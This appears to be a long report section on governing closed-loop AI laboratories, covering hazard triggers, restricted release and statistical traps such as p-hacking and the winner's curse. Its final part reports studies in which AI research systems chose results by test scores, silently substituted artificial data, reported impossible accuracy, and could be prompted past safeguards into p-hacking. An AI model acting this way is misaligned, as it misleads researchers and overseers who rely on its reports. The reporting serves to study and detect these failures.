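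A trigger can respond only to what the laboratory measures. PoLARIS's brightness readings, for instance, don't show whether a crystal is poisonous. The laboratory can add a measurement, but it will then have a growing dataset on the hazardous property to protect. Where a measurement would be too dangerous or revealing, an expert can instead read a sample of the recipes at fixed intervals.

When a trigger fires, the laboratory stops starting new experiments, brings those in progress to a safe state, secures the samples and blocks outside access to the new data. Pausing one part of the search may be enough if the rest is clearly unrelated. Laboratories doing federally funded biology in the United States have less freedom here, because the policy requires the investigator to halt the research.

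The case then goes to reviewers who have no stake in the campaign. The project team should supply facts and answer questions but not vote. A small company could use another institution's committee or a commercial one, as the 2024 policy allowed. The reviewers need the history of the search as well as the flagged result, because a steady drift towards a dangerous property may be more worrying than one high reading.

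Reviews should also be fast. The new federal review body has a normal limit of 90 days, in which a system at PoLARIS's pace could run 21,600 experiments. A small on-call panel could make a first decision within two working days and refer hard cases to a full committee. If the panel misses its deadline, the campaign should stay paused so that a slow review doesn't amount to approval.

The reviewers can let the campaign continue, restrict it or stop it. A restriction might remove an ingredient, lower a concentration limit or reduce the number of people who see the results. If they stop the campaign, they also have to deal with the software, because destroying the sample alone would achieve little. A surrogate model fitted to the results can still predict which recipes are dangerous, and an agent's notebook may describe them in plain language.

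### An example with label glue

Suppose a company runs a campaign to find a stronger glue for removable labels. Before it starts, the team names one unwelcome outcome, a glue that ordinary remover can't dissolve, because vandals could use it to jam locks. An hour after making each glue, a robot washes a sample in remover and measures how much grip is left. The trigger fires if more than 20% of the grip remains.

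In experiment 212, 90% of the grip remains, so the campaign pauses. The reviewers ask for a second wash of the same sample on another machine, and this leaves only 2% of the grip. A blocked nozzle had stopped the first machine from dispensing the remover. Since the alarm was false, the campaign resumes after the team adds a check on the volume of liquid dispensed.

In experiment 340, 35% of the grip remains after washing, and a second wash gives almost the same figure, so the alarm is real. The reviewers trace the effect to a hardening ingredient, cap its concentration and keep the recipe confidential for now.

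The glue from experiment 365 passes with 5% of its grip left. A week later, a technician finds that a leftover label from that batch won't come off the bench, whatever she uses. The trigger missed the problem because the robot tested the glue after an hour, and the glue keeps hardening for days. Lowering the threshold would have been a poor remedy because many harmless glues also keep about 5% of their grip. The team adds a test after one week and repeats it on stored samples from earlier experiments.

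### Why most alarms are false

Worrying results, like harmful requests, are usually rare, so most alarms will be false here too. Suppose a campaign runs 10,000 experiments and five produce worrying results. The trigger fires for 80% of the worrying results and 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it will catch four worrying results and raise 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 26 will be correct. If every alarm stopped the whole campaign for two days, the false ones would halt work for 200 days.

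The laboratory can reduce that cost by repeating the measurement before it calls the full panel. The rule for interpreting the repeats makes a considerable difference:

| Rule | Worrying results caught, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the first measurement | 4.0 | 100 | 4% |
| Act only if one repeat also fires the trigger | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |
| Clear the alarm only if two repeats are both normal | 3.8 | 2 | 66% |

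Clearing the alarm only after two normal repeat measurements looks best here. This rule clears 98% of the false alarms and few of the real ones. The campaign should stay paused during the repeats, and staff should remeasure the existing sample rather than make more of a suspicious material.

These figures assume that errors in repeated measurements are independent. The blocked nozzle in the glue example would probably have ruined a second wash on the same machine, so repeats are much more informative on different equipment. Repeating the one-hour test would not have identified the glue that hardened after a week, because each repeat would have produced the same reassuring result.

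The figures also depend on how common worrying results are. If the optimiser moves towards the hazard and 50 of the 10,000 results are worrying, about 29% of first alarms will be correct. Staff used to false alarms from early in a campaign may therefore dismiss alarms just when they become more reliable, so requests to raise a threshold should go to the independent reviewers. The team can estimate the miss rate by testing harmless stand-in samples that should set off the trigger.

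### What counts as an output

Reviewing results only once there is a manuscript will usually be too late, because from its first day a closed-loop laboratory produces files that others could use. A paper might describe only the best recipe, but the full data show which ingredients matter and where performance rises or falls, which could help someone with a different aim. A protocol written for machines can also be more useful than a paper's methods section, because it specifies every volume, temperature and waiting time. Someone with the same equipment might need much less practical skill to repeat the work.

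Failed experiments also belong in the review. Their results save other people from repeating the same unsuccessful work, and whether an experiment failed depends on the goal. A drug candidate that proves too toxic is useless to the company that made it, but its toxicity may interest someone who wants to cause harm.

A trained model can itself be the sensitive product. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-design software, which normally avoided toxic molecules, proposed highly toxic ones when they reversed that goal. They did this only on a computer, to warn their field.

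A laboratory that withholds its data but publishes the model fitted to them may have withheld very little. Anyone with the model can use it to find the recipe with the highest predicted value of any property it predicts, including one the laboratory was trying to avoid. The reviewers should consider the outputs together, because each may look harmless on its own.

### Open or restricted release

Most campaigns have no serious potential for misuse, and their owners can publish everything. For the few with serious potential for misuse, the strongest argument for openness is that other scientists need the data and methods to find mistakes, especially when software has picked a result from thousands of attempts. A laboratory can compromise by giving an independent team full access under a confidentiality agreement and publishing that team's conclusions. This is weaker than open scrutiny because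 mistakes are often found by people nobody would have thought to invite.

Openness also helps people who build defences. A finding about how a toxin escapes detection could help an attacker, but it could also help someone build a better detector. In software, researchers who discover a security flaw usually tell the company first and publish the details after it has had time to fix the flaw. Staged release in biology or chemistry could follow the same order, but a new vaccine or detector may take years to develop, and secrecy becomes harder to maintain over that time.

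Withholding results offers more protection when the search that produced them is hard to repeat. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of generating hypotheses is approaching zero while physical testing remains expensive. If so, withholding a list of candidates generated by a widely available model would gain very little time, because others could generate a similar list. Withholding the measurements that show which candidates work could gain much more. For example, a competitor who has Ginkgo's $422 recipe needs to make only one mixture, whereas Ginkgo's machines tested tens of thousands to find it.

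Others can learn from even a vague announcement that a search is worth attempting. Withholding results will also lose its value as laboratory robots become cheaper and more common. These are good reasons not to rely on secrecy for long, but a year's delay could still matter if someone uses it to prepare a defence.

Restricted access raises the same fairness problem as customer screening. If a laboratory shares sensitive data only with famous institutions, it may exclude a public health laboratory in a poorer country that needs the defensive information most. Access decisions should depend on the proposed work and the applicant's ability to protect the data, not on the institution's reputation.

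When the reviewers are unsure, a short delay is usually the better choice, because a laboratory can publish withheld material later but can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The delay should have an end date, after which the laboratory must either publish or persuade the reviewers to extend it. Otherwise, nobody may remember to lift the restriction.

The restriction should also be as narrow as possible. In the glue example, the company could publish the general finding about the hardening ingredient and develop a remover that works, while withholding the exact recipe. It could also let outsiders query the model through a website that blocks the dangerous region and records unusual patterns of use. A website gives the company more control than a download would, but researchers could not inspect the model directly and would lose access if the company closed the site.

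Journals can't make most of these decisions. The 2026 US policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, but the data, code and model may already be online by the time a manuscript arrives. Funders and institutions can act earlier by requiring a release plan for all of a campaign's outputs before the first experiment runs. They can also ask the reviewers to update the plan after every serious alarm.

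## How a search can produce results that look confirmed

Reviewers can clear a result for release without knowing whether it is true. Truth is often hard to judge in a closed-loop laboratory, because a search through thousands of experiments will turn up some impressive results by luck, even if nobody cheats or makes a mistake. Luck can enter through the number of tests, the decision about when to stop testing, the choice of analysis or the choice of the best result.

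### Many tests

False positives become more likely as a laboratory runs more tests. Suppose it runs k independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with threshold a. All of them come out negative with probability (1 − a)^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − a)^k

Twenty tests at 0.05 give 64%, and a hundred give more than 99%.

Tests in the same campaign are rarely independent. Mixtures on one plate may share control wells, and an unusually low control reading will make all of them look better. False positives therefore tend to occur together, which makes the chance of at least one smaller than the formula suggests but leaves the average number at a × k. GPT-5's first round at Ginkgo contained 7,502 mixtures. If none of them had differed from a control and the team had tested each one at 0.05, about 375 would have passed on average.

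The same arithmetic can also support a result. Adam tested 20 hypotheses, so luck would have produced about one false positive if all 20 had been wrong. Twelve new hypotheses passed, which is far more than luck can explain, although you can't tell from the count which of the twelve might be false. Readers can't judge this unless they know about all 20 tests. Someone who runs 20 tests and reports the one success as if it were the only test is p-hacking, and the report will look the same as an honest account of a single test.

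### Repeated looks

A laboratory can also test one claim many times as the data build up, and stop when the result becomes significant. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the consequences when two treatments are equally good and researchers compare them at the 5% level at evenly spaced intervals:

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
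|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten independent tests would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Ten looks at the same growing dataset give a lower chance because each look includes all the earlier data, so the result can't change much from one look to the next. But with enough looks, the chance approaches 100%. At PoLARIS's pace, a laboratory that tested its claim after every experiment would reach 1,000 looks in just over four days.

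*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers the reporting of randomised trials, gives a higher false-positive rate of about 19% for five interim analyses. That is Pocock's figure for ten analyses. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that McPherson also calculated nearly 20% for ten, so the CONSORT guidance probably gives the wrong number of analyses.

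Pocock illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% with five looks at the data, the p-value at any one look must fall below 0.0158 to count as significant. At the fifth look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This would have been significant in a single planned test. After five looks, Pocock considered it interesting but inconclusive.

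A closed-loop campaign that ends as soon as a recipe beats a published record has the same problem. It keeps running experiments after unlucky readings and stops at a lucky one, which then goes into the report.

### Hypotheses and analyses chosen after the results

Kerr (1998) coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. Suppose an AI research agent tests 20 ingredients, finds one that is linked to yield at the 5% level, and writes a paragraph on why chemistry would lead us to expect this. Its report may include only that hypothesis and test, and leave out the other 19 tests. Even if none of the ingredients has any effect, the agent has a 64% chance of finding at least one such link, assuming the tests are independent.

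Scientific papers usually state the hypothesis before the result. A language model that writes in this format will do the same, even if it formed the hypothesis after seeing the result and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Its explanation for the ingredient is weak evidence, as is an agent's account of an experiment's purpose.

Dropping a hypothesis after seeing the results can mislead readers as much as adding one. *When Does HARKing Hurt* (Rubin, 2017) includes silently dropping hypotheses in its definition of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). An agent that drafts ten hypotheses, tests them all and reports only the two that succeeded has done this, even if it formed all ten before seeing any data.

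Even a single analysis can have an inflated false-positive rate. Suppose a chemist has no firm view on whether an additive raises or lowers the yield. The yields with the additive turn out higher, so she tests for an increase at the 5% level. If they had been lower, she would have tested for a decrease. She runs only one test, but a large enough chance difference in either direction would have counted as a finding, so her true false-positive rate is 10%.

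Gelman and Loken (2013) describe this problem in general terms in *The garden of forking paths*. Forking paths are the many defensible choices in an analysis that can produce different conclusions from the same data. They write the test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for choices such as which measurements to exclude and which groups to compare. In a preregistered analysis, φ is fixed before anyone sees y. In deliberate fishing, a researcher tries many versions of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do something in between, running only one analysis, but one they would have changed if the data had been different. When critics raise the problem, these researchers take it as an accusation of fishing and truthfully deny it.

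Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when the questions concern health care or the military. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would a pattern found only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. A single scientific hypothesis can therefore correspond to many statistical ones. The claim "this additive stabilises the enzyme", for example, could predict a higher yield, a longer reaction or less variation between wells.

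Gelman and Loken think it is fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran. They argue that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this kind of reasoning, because a p-value describes how often data that did not occur would have looked at least as striking. They also acknowledge that multiplicity is a minor problem when real differences are large and measurements precise. For example, the best oxidant in the Toronto campaign was so far ahead of the others that it would probably have ranked first under any reasonable analysis.

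### The winner's curse

When a laboratory picks the recipe with the highest reading, it tends to pick one that is good but whose reading was also raised by chance. The best result in a search therefore tends to overstate its true value, an effect called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) point out in *The Optimizer's Curse* that it can affect any attempt to optimise using imperfect estimates.

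Suppose a laboratory makes 100 recipes and measures each one once. The true yields follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3. Each measurement adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the readings have a variance of 3² + 5² = 34 and a standard deviation of about 5.83. The highest of 100 values from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The laboratory should therefore expect its best reading to be about

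50 + 2.51 × 5.83 ≈ 64.6

Real differences between recipes account for only 9 of the 34 units of variance, and noise accounts for the other 25. On average, then, only 9/34 of a reading's distance from the mean is real. This fraction, about 26%, is the shrinkage factor. The expected true yield of the winning recipe is

50 + (9/34) × (64.6 − 50) ≈ 53.9

The winning recipe appears to beat the average recipe by 14.6 points but probably beats it by only about 4. If staff measure it again, they should expect a much lower reading, near 54, even if everything has gone well. The chance of matching the original 64.6 is about 3%.

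The size of the search also matters:

| Recipes measured once | Expected best reading | Expected true yield of that recipe | Expected true yield of the best recipe in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.0 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| 100 | 64.6 | 53.9 | 57.5 |
| 1,000 | 68.9 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

A larger search finds better recipes, but the overstatement of their yield grows more than the yield itself. Going from 100 recipes to 1,000 raises the best reading by 4.3 points but the true yield of the chosen recipe by only 1.1. The laboratory also tends to miss the recipe with the highest true yield. By a rough calculation, the highest of 100 readings comes from that recipe in only about one search in nine.

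The curse is weaker when the recipes' true yields vary more. If the true yields had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 3, the best of 100 readings would overstate its recipe's true yield by 5.6 points, about half as much as before. Smith and Winkler found the same pattern in simulations. Their *Correction to: The Optimizer’s Curse* (2007) replaced some of the figures because of an error in the simulation, but the pattern remained.

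A real laboratory doesn't know these standard deviations in advance. It can estimate the noise by measuring one recipe several times, then subtract the noise variance from the variance of all the readings. Geneticists have a similar problem when they pick the strongest results from a very large number of genetic variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a method for such studies based on Tweedie's formula. For a reading z with a noise variance of 1, the formula is

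expected true value = z + (d/dz) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the density of readings at z, which the researchers estimate from all their results. The density falls above the peak, so the added term is negative there and lowers high readings. If the readings follow a bell curve, the formula gives the same answer as the shrinkage factor. It is least reliable for the most extreme results, which always include the winner, because there are few readings there to estimate the slope.

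### Averages from adaptive sampling

Most of these problems can arise in any large experiment. Closed loops add another problem because early results determine which recipes are measured more. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under two conditions, each option's average tends to be too low.

The effect appears even in a tiny example from their paper. Suppose that recipes A and B each succeed half the time. The laboratory tries both once, then gives the third trial to whichever did better, or to A if they tied. Each of the four possible starts is equally likely:

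| First results | Third trial goes to | A's expected average | B's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| Only A succeeds | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| Only B succeeds | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both fail | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Both recipes have a true success rate of 0.5, but their averages come out at about 0.44. A recipe with a lucky start tends to be tried again, which usually brings its average back towards 0.5, while one with an unlucky start may never be tried again, so its low average stays in the records.

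The winner's curse works in the opposite direction, and both effects occur in this example. If the laboratory reports whichever recipe ends with the higher average, the reported figure will average about 0.69. This is too high because the laboratory selects the better result in each campaign, even though each recipe's own average is too low when averaged over all possible campaigns.

Nie and colleagues' first condition is that a higher average never makes an option less likely to be the next choice. The second is that results from an option that isn't chosen don't affect the choice among the others. Several standard search methods meet both conditions. A typical optimiser with a surrogate model breaks the second, because a result for one recipe changes the model's forecasts for similar recipes. When that happens and there are more than two options, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the bias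 is downwards.

The bias may not matter to a laboratory that only wants a good recipe. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, a method that gave extra trials to uncertain options soon estimated the best option accurately, while the averages of weaker options could remain too low. The bias matters more to someone who later compares ingredients using the data, because an ingredient that the software stopped testing early may look worse than it is. New measurements, with a fixed number for each option, would avoid this bias.

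### Reusing a validation set

Analysts often set aside part of their data, called a holdout or validation set, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. The first check is sound, but if the analyst uses the result to choose the next analysis, the holdout set becomes part of the search.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated two sets of 10,000 cases, one for training and one as a holdout. Each case had 10,000 variables and a label unrelated to them. A simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small threshold in both. She then combined 500 of these variables into a rule to predict the label. The rule appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

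Each coincidence was tiny. A variable passed the holdout check if its correlation with the label was at least 0.01, and by a rough calculation the average among those that passed was about 0.015. One such variable is useless for prediction, but 500 together shift the rule's score by about a third of a standard deviation in the right direction, which is enough to label 63% of the holdout cases correctly. The coincidences disappear in new data.

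Dwork and colleagues note that common methods of resampling the same data, such as cross-validation, would not have solved the problem. The problem is most serious for AI research agents that analyse stored data, because an agent can easily consult the same holdout set thousands of times. A physical laboratory has some protection, since every new measurement brings new noise. But if the laboratory checks every round on the same batch of cell lysate, the search may settle on recipes that suit that batch, and further checks on it will not reveal the mistake.

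### Four kinds of claim

A successful campaign can lead to several different claims, and the evidence for one may say little about another:

| Claim | Main statistical threats |
|---|---|
| The recipe works, in that it beats a stated alternative | Many tests, repeated looks, forking paths |
| It is the best recipe | Winner's curse, and good recipes abandoned after an unlucky start |
| A particular mechanism explains the result | Hypotheses written after the results, forking paths |
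| The result holds elsewhere | Reuse of the same validation data or materials |

In the 100-recipe example, a single measurement supports these claims to very different degrees. The recipe with the best reading, 64.6, has an expected true yield of 53.9, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. It has about a 93% chance of beating the average recipe, but only about an 11% chance of being the best of the 100 and under a 1% chance of truly yielding 60 or more. The measurement therefore gives a company good evidence if it only needs a better-than-average recipe, but almost none if it plans to advertise a yield of 64.6.

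Measuring the winner more times would make the estimate of its yield more certain but would not explain the yield. Adam's result for the gene BCY1, for example, was statistically strong but had a rival explanation. Testing a mechanism requires an experiment that can distinguish between such explanations, which repeating the original comparison can't do.

Whether a result holds elsewhere also depends partly on facts that no correction to the original data can supply. Even a perfect estimate of how much test protein a Ginkgo mixture yields could not have predicted how well the mixture makes other proteins.

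### Whether a Bayesian analysis avoids these problems

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data arrive, and updates it with the data to give a posterior. Some statisticians argue that such an analysis needs no correction for a search. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes Dawid's 1994 statement of this view: the posterior already takes account of all the data, so it is the same whether researchers chose the quantity in advance or because of its result.

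The 100-recipe calculation supports Dawid's argument. The estimate of 53.9 used the reading, the mean and the two standard deviations, but not the number of recipes. A recipe chosen in advance would get the same estimate if it read 64.6. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) analyses a similar set-up and defines selection bias as the difference between an estimate that ignores the selection and one that accounts for it. For the 100 recipes, this difference is zero if the mean and standard deviations are right.

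The correction depends heavily on that condition. If the laboratory wrongly believed that the true yields had a standard deviation of 10, its shrinkage factor would be 0.8, and it would estimate the winner's yield at 61.7 instead of 53.9. A prior that treated every yield as equally likely would leave the estimate uncorrected at 64.6. Dawid himself attributed such failures to poor priors.

If the laboratory doesn't know the average yield, it has to estimate it from the other recipes. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a version by Senn in which the posterior for the winning treatment depends on how many others there are and on their average, but not on the fact that it won. The laboratory therefore has to keep the poor results in the analysis. If it kept only the ten best of its 100 readings, it would see an average of about 60 and might mistake that for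 the typical yield.

How the laboratory searches also matters. Suppose it makes a new recipe each time, measures it once, and reports the first reading above 60. With the right prior, the usual estimate for that recipe is correct. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves that no separate correction is necessary when selection acts jointly on true values and data, as it does here. If the laboratory instead measures the same recipe repeatedly, discards the low readings and reports the first one above 60, the usual estimate will be too high, because only the noise has changed between attempts. It can avoid this bias by analysing all the readings.

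Bayesians make a similar argument about repeated looks. They often compare two hypotheses using a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one predicted the data than the other. They multiply it by the odds before the experiment to get the posterior odds, and the reason for stopping doesn't enter the calculation. If one hypothesis specifies the data's probabilities completely and is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however often someone looks. With repeated tests at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

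De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, examined when posterior odds can be trusted. They first repeated a simulation by Rouder that stopped collecting data when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Across 20,000 runs under each hypothesis, the odds were accurate, because runs with odds of 10 to 1 came from the favoured hypothesis about ten times as often as from the other. But this simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used.

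When de Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the true effect at a single realistic size and used a common default prior, early stopping produced odds that were too high on average. This prior can be unrealistic. In their example of a new fertiliser for corn that normally grows to two metres, it gives a probability of more than one in twenty that the fertiliser adds at least six metres. They conclude that only someone whose prior adequately represents their actual beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule.

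Few closed-loop laboratories are likely to meet that standard. Programmers often choose a surrogate model's prior partly because it makes the calculations easy, and that prior may fit familiar recipes well but fit the ones the search ends up with badly. A Bayesian analysis of all the data is still much better than taking the top reading at face value, and the laboratory can check how much the estimate changes under other reasonable priors. But the analysis only covers possibilities in the model, so it can't rule out a mechanism nobody included or show that a recipe will work in another building.

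Gelman (*In one of life's horrible ironies*, 2014) noticed that he had written one paper on why researchers usually don't have to worry about multiple comparisons and another, with Loken, on why they should. The two papers are compatible. The first recommends fitting one model to all the comparisons together, which pulls extreme results towards the rest. The second warns against taking a p-value at face value when researchers chose the analysis based on the data.

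### Whether a complete log is enough

Software in a closed-loop laboratory can record every experiment and analysis, which few people do by hand. A complete record shows readers every test, and they can correct for all of them if the laboratory fixed its list of tests before seeing the data. As Dwork and colleagues explain, it is then easy to account for the number of tests. With 20 planned tests, for instance, a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

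Counting tests is much less useful when each result influences the next test. In the random-number experiment, a log could have listed all 10,000 variables and the final check of the prediction rule. The analyst checked only one rule for accuracy, so a reader who counted rules would have found nothing to correct. The problem was that the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the variables, and the reader would have had to work out how that affected the final check.

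A log also doesn't include the analyses an agent would have run if the data had been different. Software has an advantage over people here, because a laboratory can rerun the whole search on simulated data with no real effect and count how often the software reports a discovery. Adam's software did this on a small scale by assigning the strain labels at random many times. The method works only if the software and its settings remain available and people didn't steer the search. Nobody could rerun the GPT-5 campaign this way, because staff changed the materials and the model's tools between rounds.

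Finally, the log must cover everything that could have led to a reported success. It might omit trial runs before the official start, abandoned campaigns, or results that a person saw elsewhere and used to choose the goal. If ten laboratories each run one well-logged test of the same non-existent effect, the chance that at least one appears to find it is still 40%, and no laboratory's log will show the other nine tests.

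### Whether the timing of a hypothesis matters

The philosophical objection is that evidence supports a hypothesis equally well no matter when someone wrote the hypothesis down. General relativity gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades before Einstein finished the theory. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) reviews twelve harms that Kerr attributed to HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. Rubin argues that these harms are misconceived, have other causes or lack evidence, or that Kerr overlooked the protection that peer review and open data provide. He thinks it is too early to blame the practice for science's low replication rates.

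The objection is sound as a point about logic. Bayes' rule includes the probability of the data under each hypothesis, but not the date the hypothesis was proposed. Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for general relativity because the theory gave a definite answer and Einstein had no adjustable number to make it fit.

For a reader who sees only the final report, how strongly a success supports a real effect depends on how many ingredients the agent tested. Suppose a real effect would always pass a test at the 5% level. If the agent names one ingredient in advance, it is 20 times as likely to report a success if the effect is real as if it isn't. If it instead tests 20 ingredients and reports whichever one passes, it will have a success to report 64% of the time even when none of them does anything. A reported success is then only about 1.6 times as likely if at least one ingredient has a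 real effect as if none does.

The date matters because readers can use it to judge how much freedom the agent had to fit its hypothesis to the data. Someone with the results for all 20 ingredients can judge this directly, which supports Rubin's point about open data. The date then adds little, provided the reader also knows which other hypotheses and analyses the agent would have accepted. This is very hard to know when the agent uses a language model that can explain almost any pattern.

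## What tests of AI research agents have found

An AI research agent can try far more analyses than a person, but it may still be open about how it searched. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes asking the coding agent Claude Code whether a dataset on 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported that the strongest link was between more education and fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). It called the analysis exploratory and said it had compared every pair, so a reader could discount the p-value.

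A single honest answer doesn't show how agents usually behave, and several teams have tested their behavior under controlled conditions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates two reasons an analysis can go wrong. The analyst may lack the skill to find the right answer, or may let something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Researchers studying p-hacking by people have mostly taken skill for granted and worried about pressure, but with AI agents, both skill and resistance to pressure are in doubt.

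### Choosing results by their test scores

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a method to training data, compare versions on a validation set, and use a separate test set once at the end. Luo and colleagues investigated whether the systems used test scores to decide which result to report.

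The team invented a puzzle in which a program must work out whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Because the puzzle was new, the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The team took five candidate studies from each of 20 projects, choosing candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. This change would not affect the choice of a system that ignored test scores.

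| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

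Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate with the original scores, but chose it almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory changed its choices less, but the shift was still far too large to be chance. Both systems were therefore using test scores in their search for the best candidate.

The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates results in ordinary use, when test and validation scores usually agree. The inflation is greater when the test set is smaller. By a rough calculation, if five candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, picking the one with the best score on 10,000 test cases overstates its accuracy by about half a percentage point. With only 100 test cases, the overstatement would be nearly 5 points.

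The software around the language model is also partly the cause. Both systems pass test results to the component that scores the candidates. A more capable model might ignore these results, but withholding them until the choice of candidate is final would be safer.

### Substituted data and other faults

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems trained their methods on the test data. They mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test cases, which limited a method that had not used the test labels to an accuracy of about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used those labels.

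Neither system did this, but each cut down or replaced the data in some of its 20 runs. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one run and made an artificial one in another, according to its logs to work faster. Neither paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 used part of the data or made its own in five runs. Three of these reported 100% accuracy, which was impossible on the data it was supposed to use, and some of the papers did not mention the substitution.

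The findings reached a wider audience in May 2026. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Shah told the World Conferences on Research Integrity that both systems had made up data and p-hacked. Shah was referring to the results already in the preprint. It describes systems that ran experiments on artificial datasets, which is different from inventing measurements. The effect on a reader is similar, though, if a system's paper presents the score as a result on the original data.

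The remaining two tests found more carelessness than favouritism. In one, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, though the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until the team showed it the best previous score on each dataset. The share of easy datasets among its choices then rose from 18% to 47%. Choosing easier datasets would make its methods look better than they are, whatever the reason for the choice.

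In the other test, the systems could report either of two equally valid measures of accuracy, or both. In all 20 runs where the team listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, including the ten where it made the results look worse than the other would have. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it replaced both with something else. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose the measure to improve its results.

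The study covers two systems from 2025 in one field. Newer systems may behave better or worse, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to them.

### Detecting faults from papers and from logs

Most readers see only the finished paper. To test how much this matters, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit the systems' projects. For each of the four faults, they assembled 100 projects with the fault and 100 without. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs.

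| Fault | Caught from the paper | False alarms from the paper | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measure of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Result chosen by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The auditor's verdicts were 51% correct overall when it saw only the paper, about the same as chance. Adding the logs and code raised this to 74%. The improvement was large for results chosen by test score, because the logs include the losing candidates that the paper leaves out.

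An accuracy of 74% is too low for an automatic verdict. The auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a particular fault, fewer than one flag in four would be correct. The test may also have been easier than a real audit. The auditor had rules that specified which fault to look for. Some faults were rare, so the team planted them by hand and sometimes edited the logs to match. An agent that left part of its work out of the log would be harder to catch. However, a stronger model or a human expert might do better with the same material.

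### Whether agents p-hack without being asked

Luo's systems selected results because of how their developers had built them. A general coding agent has no built-in step for choosing among candidates, so its user's instructions may matter more. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in 640 sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, using political science datasets.

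Later papers describe its findings differently. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites it as evidence that models tailor their conclusions to what the researcher seems to want. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) cites it as evidence that explicit prompting can get around an agent's safeguards and produce inflated estimates, while ordinary or mildly slanted requests change little. The difference matters to a laboratory because honest researchers could get p-hacked results without knowing it if a hopeful tone were enough. If it takes an explicit request, the main risk comes from users who want such results, and the request will be in the logs.

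Miao's description is more specific and fits what Bertran and colleagues found in their own experiment. The 640 sessions are therefore better evidence that people can prompt an agent to p-hack than that agents p-hack unprompted.

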